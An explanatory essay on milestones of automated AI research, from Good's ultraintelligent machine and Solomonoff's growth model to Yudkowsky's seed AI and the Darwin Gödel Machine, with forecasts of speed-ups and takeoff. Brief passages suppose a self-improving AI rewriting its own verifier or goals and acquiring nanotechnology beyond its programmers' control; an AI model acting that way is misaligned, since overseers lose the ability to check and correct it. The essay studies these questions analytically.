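# Milestones of automated AI research, from seed AI to the superhuman coder

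## What a milestone of automated AI research has to specify

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of making better AI systems. Companies already use AI for part of that work, especially writing code. Since the 1960s, people have proposed names for the point at which machines would do enough of it to change the pace of the whole field, including the ultraintelligent machine, seed AI, the automated AI researcher and the superhuman coder. Most of these involve the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. If the rounds come fast enough, the result might be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems' own contribution to the research.

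Whether a given milestone would set that off depends on what the research consists of and what slows it down. People in the field call this work AI R&D (research and development), meaning all the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems.

### The research loop

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A computer sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them using large amounts of data, a process called training. Much of AI research is about finding better ways to train these systems.

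Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if it saw its training data in a different order. She picks that question over a dozen others and plans a comparison between two small models that differ only in the order of their data. She writes the code, then waits for a share of the company's chips. When the runs finish, one model scores slightly higher, and she has to decide whether the gain is real, caused by a bug, or limited to small models. If the gain holds up in larger tests, her colleagues use the new order in the next large training run, which produces a model for release, and then they start the process again.

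Real research has loops inside loops. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a typical month at a leading company, in which many teams each do about one small training run a week and individuals do tiny runs in between to debug their code. While one team writes or thinks, another team's experiment uses the chips. They divide this activity into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). They expect AI to take over implementation sooner, because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can check whether code works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes nearly the same distinction, between engineering and research.

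Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* and found that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but matters a great deal to whether a project succeeds. This planning draws on what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A machine could therefore take over most of the hours researchers work without taking over most of what determines progress.

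Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on the US database of occupations and their tasks, divides the work more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). But a count of automated tasks doesn't show how the steps depend on one another. A failure at any one step can constrain the entire loop, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out.

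### Hardware, software and effective compute

AI improves through hardware progress and software progress. In this literature, hardware progress mostly means more computing power, or "compute", from more and better chips. Software progress means the gains from better algorithms, data and training methods with compute held fixed. Most arguments about an intelligence explosion concentrate on software because a company can apply a better algorithm to its existing chips almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

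Forecasters put both channels on one scale by using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. They convert an algorithmic improvement into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this method through several earlier forecasts. If a company trains its next model with three times the computing power, using methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute increases sixfold.

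"The same result" means nothing until someone chooses a measure of capability, as AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2026. It added that a single figure for "training compute" looks increasingly doubtful as a summary of what makes a model capable. An estimate of software progress can also depend heavily on the direction of measurement. One can ask how much less compute the methods of 2025 need to match a system from 2015, or how much more compute the methods of 2015 would need to match a system from 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that the second number is much larger, since old methods may scale badly to new abilities, but it is also much harder to measure.

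Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to test research ideas. It is scarce and may account for most of a laboratory's spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The estimate covers one company in one year, and some of the remainder was not strictly for experiments. It is still hard to reconcile with the month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, in which the big training run uses most of the chips. If testing ideas uses up the compute, a laboratory with unlimited free programmers would still have to wait to run its experiments.

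### Three speeds

Claims that AI has made research "several times faster" can refer to three different quantities.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI help than without it. Even this measure has several versions, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models. Redwood Research prefers to define uplift as the factor by which all of a company's staff would have to speed up, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding, for the company to be indifferent about giving up AI assistance in exchange.

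Other versions of the question give other numbers. One can ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but that work may include things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of a tool that draws a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI does save the hours needed to build it, in one sense, but that saving is worth very little. One can also ask how many extra employees would be as useful as the AI. That number has to be discounted, because extra people help less than faster people. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains part of the reason. While a second factory with the same inputs doubles the output of goods, a second research team that does the same work as the first adds no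 new discovery.

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than without it. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the multiplier is 5 if one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. Computing power may not increase much in either case.

Another measure is how fast overall capability rises. Part of that rise comes from larger training runs, which need more chips, and faster researchers don't directly make chips arrive sooner.

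### Why instant coding might only double the pace

A ten-week project might involve five weeks of coding and five weeks of everything else, including choosing the question, waiting for experiments, and arguing about the results. If the coding became instantaneous, the project would still take five weeks, so it would be only twice as fast.

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for programs only some of whose parts can run faster. If a share *p* of the time goes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole goes faster by

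1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at one half, coding eight times faster gives a speed-up of about 1.8, and coding a hundred times faster gives 1.98, so most of the benefit comes early. The speed-up also applies only to software. If software supplies two thirds of overall progress and larger training runs supply the other third, doubling the pace of software progress makes capability rise about 1.67 times as fast (two thirds of 2, plus one third). Anthropic has seen the law apply to its own work, where human review became a bottleneck once AI systems were writing more of the code.

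One half is a reasonable share for a rough example. Kwa uses it because it is about the median of what colleagues find plausible, and some of Owen's interviewees gave descriptions of their work that implied AI agents might take over half their hours. Owen adds that nobody knows how much this would speed up projects.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think people rely too heavily on Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed list of tasks, when research can change its list. They imagine an AI that is very bad at implementing experiments but very good at choosing them. Implementation takes as long as before, yet progress could more than double because researchers learn more from each experiment. That seems right, but it is an argument about research taste, and it applies less to an AI that only writes code. Such an AI does let the company reorganise around faster coding. The company can catch bugs before an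 expensive run, design smaller experiments, or temporarily give all the chips to the most valuable project, which no longer leaves them idle while its members write code. With those adjustments, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding a hundred times faster would speed up software progress about fivefold.

In economic terms, the disagreement is about whether code can substitute for the other parts of research. The ceiling of two holds when code and everything else are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is useless without more of the other. A common alternative, the Cobb-Douglas function, lets plentiful code partly make up for scarce thinking. In Kwa's version, a researcher's output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the factor by which code increases and *β* is the share of time that went to coding before AI. Output then has no ceiling, and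 with *β* at one half, eight times as much code gives 2.83 times the output.

Kwa also argues against the strict ceiling. If code were useless without matching amounts of everything else, sensible researchers would never produce more than twice as much of it, yet Anthropic reports a far larger increase. The argument holds only if the new lines are worth roughly as much as the old ones, and Kwa gives reasons they might not be, including that the new code may be wordier or barely useful.

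Redwood Research extends the calculation from labour to capability. It assumes that software progress is proportional to (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45, and that software accounts for two thirds of overall progress. If experiment compute stays constant, these constants give the following:

| Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
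| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 2.70 |

A company whose staff worked four times as fast would see capability rise about 1.75 times as fast, and its staff would have to work more than five times as fast to double its overall pace. These figures are speeds at a given moment and don't account for the fact that good ideas tend to get harder to find.

The exponents are judgement calls. Redwood Research also considers 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those the fourfold uplift yields 1.3 to 2.1 overall. An informal poll reported by Kokotajlo and Lifland gives a little independent support for Redwood's exponent of 0.45 on compute. It asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60 per cent of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower that to 40 per cent for researchers at the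 leading companies, whose work needs more compute. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4, which is close to Redwood's, but it relies on a tiny poll and an adjustment, and Redwood's figure is based on one forecaster's intuition.

### Four questions for any milestone

A definition of a milestone has to specify what does the improving, which part of AI research it covers, what standard it is compared against, and what is expected to follow once the milestone is reached. Definitions often specify one or two of these carefully and leave the reader to infer the rest.

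The improver may be a single program that rewrites its own code, or it may be many copies of one model and the people who direct them. Such a group usually improves a successor to the model rather than the model itself. Arguments about a single program do not necessarily apply to the group, which has to divide up its work and share its chips.

Coverage can range from coding alone to the entire research loop, and beyond it to chip design. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. Epoch AI illustrates the gap by contrasting adapting a small language model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. A list of human tasks can instead understate automation, because AI systems may not need to write each other memos and may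 make progress in ways that look nothing like the present loop.

A milestone has to specify its standard of comparison, because "as good as a human" can mean many things. The human could be a company's median researcher or its best one, with or without AI tools, and the company might be able to afford thousands of copies of the machine or only a few. "Without AI" also needs a definition, because companies now use models to generate training data and grade other models' answers, and a laboratory with no AI could not do much of today's training. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the no-AI side of their comparison use AI in a fixed role, as a source of data or a subject of experiments, but not to improve the research process itself. They admit that this rule is inelegant. Without something like it, the multiplier would be enormous for reasons that have little to do with machines doing research.

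The definition of a milestone usually comes with a forecast of what happens after it is reached. Forecasters call the period between an early milestone and a much higher one the takeoff, and each forecaster specifies which two milestones they mean. A company could, at least in principle, establish that its AI writes code as well as its best engineer. The claim that capability then climbs rapidly needs further premises about experiment compute, research taste, and how quickly the good ideas run out. Two people can accept the same definition and disagree on all of these premises.

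## The ultraintelligent machine and the machine equal to the computer science community

The ultraintelligent machine is the oldest well-known milestone of automated AI research, and its standard of comparison is one of the most demanding. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early work on the subject, lists a 1951 prediction by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, but Good's short argument is the one that later writers keep quoting.

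### Good's argument, step by step

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Designing machines is intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be a better designer than any person. The claim that the process repeats and gathers speed is harder to justify. Good leaves the repetition implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers fills in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design a better machine than people can, then it can design one better than itself. The same is true of its successor, and so on.

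Good's argument moves from "any man" to "people" without comment. No single person would design an ultraintelligent machine. Suppose a field of 5,000 researchers designed one that was as useful as twenty of the best of them. It would far surpass any one person, so it seems to meet Good's definition, but it would add only 0.4 per cent to the field's strength. Working alone, it might never match what the 5,000 achieved when they designed it. Good could answer that the machine would have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have, or that its owners could make thousands of copies. The first answer needs a supporting argument, and the second depends on how much the copies would cost.

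The definition is also stronger than the argument requires, because the argument relies only on skill at designing machines. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, which could be hopeless at everything else. Chalmers generalizes this point. His argument can replace intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming, as long as systems with more of that ability can build systems with still more. In principle the process could start below human level, as in the later idea of seed AI. But an explosion in programming ability would matter outside programming only if other abilities, such as doing science, rose along with it.

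### The proportionality thesis

Every machine in a sequence could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains never take the machines more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

To exclude this case, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can produce a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, intelligence would have risen more than a hundredfold.

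Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes several ways it could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish as in the example, or a more intelligent system may not be a better designer. He still finds the assumption plausible, and his main evidence is the case of Turing. He suggests that Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

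Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem correct, and a single example can't support a claim about dozens of successive generations. Thorstad has not shown that returns fall fast enough to stop the process, but he mainly argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion.

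The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence, so the argument relies heavily on those judgements.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, mostly avoided that problem by counting scientists. Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, listed one past milestone and six future ones:

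| Milestone | What it consists of | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group, the start of AI's modern phase | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including "creative" problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that could usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of the content | About the same time as C |
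| E | A machine with general problem-solving capacity near a human's, in its intended fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with a capacity near that of the computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with a capacity many times that of the computer science community | About 11 years after the start of his growth model |

Milestones E and F separate the two standards that Good treats as one. A machine at E is roughly equivalent to one more scientist. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, so he thought ten thousand copies of the E machine would be about enough to reach F. Copying was central to his case because training the first machine would be very expensive, but its owners could transfer its memory contents to the next one at little cost.

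Self-improvement, by contrast, plays a small part in Solomonoff's account. He calls milestone C a critical point and mentions two programs that had failed at it. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver could not improve its own methods, and Lenat's Eurisko could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. But he expects the explosion to come later, from a growing population of artificial scientists who make computers cheaper.

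### The growth equation

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The community then grows at the rate

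d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

and computing becomes cheaper at the rate

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Solomonoff derived the constant *A* from the historical record. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years when only people are working (*c* = 1), so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. When machines have doubled the size of the community, the price halves every two years.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x* in terms of *c*, namely *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*). Substituting that into the equation for the community gives

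d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

A quantity that grows in proportion to the square of its size reaches infinity at a particular date, whereas one that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. Solomonoff gave the date of infinity as 4.62 years from the start for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. (Exact integration gives slightly less: 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays that date by only about 17 years, because computing becomes cheaper in the meantime.

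With *R* = 0.1, the community develops as follows:

| Size of community (*c*) | Years from start | Computing power per dollar (*x*) | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |

At *c* = 2 the machines contribute as much as the people, which is milestone F. The community takes more than five years to reach that point and less than six more to grow to 100 times its original size. Without the feedback, if the price kept halving every four years, the same spending would take about 30 years to produce a community that large.

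Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. At the existing rate of progress, the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million in 2025. He started the equation in 2025 with spending of $10 million a year, which corresponds to *R* = 0.1 and puts the infinity in about 2036. He did not expect an actual infinity, and wrote that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought a factor of at least 100 very likely within those 11 years, which was enough for milestone G.

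### Whether more researchers make computing cheaper faster

Solomonoff said the critical part of his model was the continuing exponential fall in the price of computing. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that relying on undiscovered ones was a matter of faith.

Solomonoff's equation fits poorly with the later history of semiconductors. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that research productivity in the field fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, in line with Moore's law, by greatly increasing the labour and capital it put into research. Under the equation, eighteen times the research effort should have made progress eighteen times as fast, but the pace only held steady.

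An eighteenfold decline in research productivity over 43 years of two-year doublings means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. Adding this increase to Solomonoff's equation, with *R* still at 0.1, delays the point of infinite growth from 11 years to roughly 14 or 15. The community in his model grows fast enough to make up for the extra research required. Diminishing returns would have to be much steeper to prevent the explosion by themselves, as they might be when chips approach physical limits.

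The time it takes to make a new chip is a more serious obstacle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) replaces continuous growth with distinct generations of machines. Growth can then reach infinity by a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the improvements are, though it may still be faster than exponential. In the table above, the price of computing eventually halves every two weeks, and no known way of building and equipping chip factories is that fast.

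Solomonoff also treats a community a hundred times as large as a hundred times as productive. Trammell's point about duplicated discoveries suggests that this is an overestimate, but Solomonoff suspected it was an underestimate. He wrote in an afterthought that it is better to have two experts in the same head than two in the same room, because the parts of one large machine could share everything, while human scientists can share only what they can convey in speech. A machine with *n* times the capacity might therefore do far more than *n* times the science. He thought he might have overestimated the machine needed for milestone F by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, which would roughly cancel a possible underestimate of the cost of brain-equivalent hardware. He offered no measurements for either correction.

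### Experiments and partial automation

Good treats machine design as intellectual work. His argument allows no time or money for building and testing a machine, which is necessary to find out whether its design is better. Solomonoff includes a budget but spends all of it on artificial scientists, leaving nothing for prototypes, factories or computing time for experiments. Cheaper computing would also lower the cost of some experiments, particularly those that run entirely on computers, but it would help much less with trials of a new manufacturing process. Leaving out experiments can matter a lot even for software. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on labour, a hundredfold increase in research labour speeds up software progress only about thirteenfold if experiment compute stays fixed.

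Both authors also say little about the years in which machines do only part of the research. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so human designers disappear from his account as soon as the first one exists. Solomonoff keeps people in the community, but he treats each machine that joins it as a complete scientist. His equation cannot easily represent a machine that writes excellent code but cannot choose an experiment, because that machine's value depends on how quickly people can choose experiments for it.

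Sandberg (2009) observes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Solomonoff's equation also sets time zero at near-human machine intelligence and assumes that computers add little to the research community before then. But Sandberg reports that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge pointed out in 1993 that computers were already helping to design computers. Any such help would already be part of the historical trend from which Solomonoff took his four-year halving time.

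Hans Moravec, who developed several models from Vinge's ideas, included both human and machine effort from the beginning. In the version Sandberg describes, people add to knowledge at a constant rate, and computers add to it at a rate that rises exponentially with accumulated knowledge. Knowledge grows almost in a straight line for a long time, then curves upwards and goes to infinity. The model adds the two kinds of effort together as if they were interchangeable, so a machine that could do only half the work would never be delayed by the half left to people.

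## Seed AI: a program that understands and rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. He gave this definition in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November, and wrote there that he had invented the term. The idea is that a program well below human level could start the process Good expected from an ultraintelligent machine, as long as it could work on its own code.

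Yudkowsky was replying to Rob Harris, who had compared seed AI to the evolution of life and dismissed the idea that it might become a self-aware enemy. He answered that greater-than-human intelligence was the whole point, and that it required self-awareness only in the sense that the program has a model of itself. Harris then asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI* (1999), Yudkowsky referred him to design notes on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

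The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length work on making AI benevolent, distinguishes between representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. A program can represent something if its data structures can hold it. It notices when it can tell a meaningful structure from random numbers, and it understands when it grasps what the thing is for and how it fits into the world. It invents when it starts from a goal, such as rapid transportation, and designs something that achieves it, such as a bicycle. Any text editor can represent source code, but a seed AI would also need to understand what each part of its code contributes to its intelligence and invent a better part.

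The same glossary takes its definition of seed AI from Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), which describes an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The 1999 definition describes an ability that a program could in principle acquire on a particular day, whereas the 2001 definition describes the programmers' goal, so a program could meet it years before making any useful change to itself. The wiki entry on seed AI at LessWrong, an online forum, adds that the AI improves itself without human intervention. That would exclude the early stages of Yudkowsky's own design, in which programmers do nearly all of the improving.

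### The cycle and its two stopping points

The 1999 message describes the cycle in one sentence. Yudkowsky filled in the details in a long chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection of research on AI with broad abilities. Put together, the steps are:

1. Programmers write an AI that is less intelligent than they are but has access to its own code.
2. The AI improves small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supply.
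3. The improved AI is more intelligent, so it can find improvements that the previous version could not.
4. The cycle repeats until the AI reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

Step 3 is the most important. Yudkowsky compares it to a ladder and asks whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. An optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster, applies the techniques it has and then can improve nothing further. A program that searches for improvements can continue for longer, but Yudkowsky expects each further gain to require exponentially more computing. A more capable AI would always be able to find some minor improvement, but would still depend on its programmers for new kinds of improvement. At the last stage, the AI's own changes would sometimes make it smart enough to find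 new kinds by itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin, or how fast progress would be afterwards.

He did not regard the cycle as an easy way to create AI. In another message (2002), he guessed that 80 per cent of the effort to build a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making it benevolent. The first goals he listed in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) were modest. The AI's parts should work separately, and then produce one thought together, with every step arranged in advance.

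An AI that stopped at hardware limits would have the best program it could find for its computer, while one that reached nanotechnology, which here means building objects to atomic specifications, could make a better computer. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a one-kilogram mechanical nanocomputer that performs 10²¹ operations per second, compared with roughly 10¹⁷ for a human brain. An AI that had run out of improvements on a computer as powerful as a brain could therefore get ten thousand times the computing power by building this nanocomputer. Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001 was a single seed AI that did this about as fast as physical processes allowed.

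### Target dates of 2005 and 2010

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity first, and he said that 2010 was not the most likely date. He later recalled that his real guess for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence had been about 2008 to 2015, which he had widened to 2005 to 2020 to be safe. He has also asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

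The plan originally relied on volunteers and a new software industry, because Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. He switched to a private research team after the Singularity Institute, a non-profit, was created in July 2000, explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. No seed AI had been built by either date, which is some evidence against the estimate of resources but little evidence about whether the cycle would work once somebody had the 80 per cent.

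### Which layers may change

People already improve the way they learn, but this is not usually considered an intelligence explosion. In February 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed three degrees of self-modification, using the brain as his example, and Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002). Goertzel specified a fixed layer only for the ordinary human brain. The other entries in the third column follow from his descriptions.

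| Brain | What changes | What stays fixed | Yudkowsky's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | High-level methods of learning and representing knowledge | Low-level learning algorithms and mechanisms of representation | Weak self-improvement, or learning |
| Enhanced | Neurotransmitters and the electrical properties of neurons | The general plan of neurons and synapses | Strong self-improvement, by changing cognitive content |
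| Rebuilt from molecules | The neurons and synapses themselves, replaced by other structures | Nothing in the brain's design | Strong self-improvement, by changing source code |

In weak self-improvement, something already powerful works on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, which has grown roughly exponentially while the brains producing it have stayed the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve whatever produces them. He concluded that the history of culture can't be used to predict how fast a seed AI would improve, since its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

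His division between content and code doesn't fit Goertzel's middle case very well, since a new neurotransmitter looks more like a change of mechanism than of content. The boundary between weak and strong is more useful. It depends on whether the layer that produces the improvements itself changes.

### Is there a threshold of unlimited self-improvement?

Step 3 might work a few times and then stop. AI researchers had seen self-improving programs stall so often that some dismissed the idea as the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asks whether there is a level of capability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this universality, by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program.

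A human-level AI might be able to build its equal but nothing better. Hall calculates from Moore's law that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times as fast and could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Even at that speed, it might be unable to learn certain things, however long it ran.

The history of the field supports the sceptics. Hall considers Lenat's AM and Eurisko the programs that came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, and both stopped making progress. Yudkowsky had called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. Genetic programming, which breeds programs through variation and selection, reached a similar limit. There is also a general argument that a program learns quickly only if it has strong built-in assumptions about what it will find, and that those assumptions restrict what it can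 learn.

Hall answers that evolution faces the same search problem and, by that reasoning, should have stalled at single-celled life. He finds the example of science most compelling. Individual scientists have limited memories, become set in their ways, and die, but the scientific community has no apparent upper limit on what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. Hall therefore concludes that universality is possible, but unlimited feedback requires many AIs at the level of research scientists. He expects this to make any takeoff slower than others had imagined.

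Science is good evidence that learning can continue for centuries without reaching a ceiling, but scientists' brains did not improve along with their theories. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement, and we can learn much less from it about whether a mind can keep redesigning itself. Hall's requirement of a community is also less restrictive than it sounds if copies of one program can start from different assumptions. Hall wrongly expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, whereas coding is the part of AI research that companies have automated furthest.

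### Yampolskiy's classification

Programs that change their own code are common, and few of them have anything to do with rising intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes how the code looks without changing the underlying algorithm. Some computer viruses do this to avoid detection.
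- **Self-improvement** makes a program perform better while its basic method stays the same. Returns usually diminish quickly.
- **Recursive self-improvement** can replace the method completely, more than once, and each version is better than the last at making further improvements.

Yampolskiy illustrates the middle level with a program that optimises other programs and can also optimise itself. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive improvement either, although inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 he knew of no working software at the recursive level.

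He also asks whether some of the code must stay unchanged, such as the AI's goals or the module that verifies each new version. If the AI can rewrite the verifier, no higher module checks the new one. Testing is also difficult, because a change may make a program better at chess and worse at poker, and nobody knows how to measure intelligence far above the tester's own. Small bugs could accumulate over many versions until the program fails. And just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, a growing system might become too complex to understand itself.

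Yampolskiy sketches a proof that intentional recursive self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a harder problem, it could already solve that problem, because the rewriting was part of the solution. This seems to prove too much, since by the same reasoning a student who will understand calculus after a year of study already understands it. The important questions about a seed AI are how long the rewriting takes and whether the result makes the next rewrite easier.

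### Legible code, one system and cheap tests

Yudkowsky imagined that programmers would write the important parts of the AI's mind by hand. The author of each function in such a program could explain its purpose, so understanding the code comes close to understanding the mind. *The Plan to Singularity* calls source code the natural domain of AI, and Yudkowsky hoped to give the AI a built-in sense for code comparable to human vision.

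A table in *Creating Friendly AI* includes an alternative, "self-opaque neural nets", along with an AI that lacks the skill to fully rewrite its goals. A network that could not inspect itself would be easier for its programmers to correct, so the table lists these among the assumptions that a cautious designer should not rely on.

The idea of a single seed AI also fits with that of a private research team. If one program contains everything relevant to its intelligence, a few people can write it and one copy can improve it, with little of the difficulty of coordinating a large laboratory.

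Fast cycles also require quick tests. In Yudkowsky's chapter, the young AI works on components with simple internal measures, such as how quickly a component retrieves a concept. It could test thousands of such changes in a day. But a faster component may not improve general intelligence, and the AI may have to build and educate a complete new system to find out whether a new architecture thinks better.

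### A trained network as a seed AI

A modern neural network has readable source code, but that code contains very little of what the network has learned. The code specifies the network's structure and how to train it. The network's abilities are in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do.

A network that writes good code can read and modify its own training program, and might understand exactly why a change should help. But editing that program doesn't change the existing network. The edit only helps if somebody trains another network, which takes chips and time and produces a successor with different weights. The network could also change its own weights directly through further training, but it would do so without understanding those weights, much as a person changes their brain by studying.

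A trained network can therefore meet the 1999 definition for its code but not for its weights. The definition did not distinguish between the two because they would have been the same thing in a hand-written program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A third layer is the ordinary software around a network that lets it use tools and work through a task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrites this layer. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the new system tests its changes on coding problems instead.

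The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks at first, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

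After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best one.

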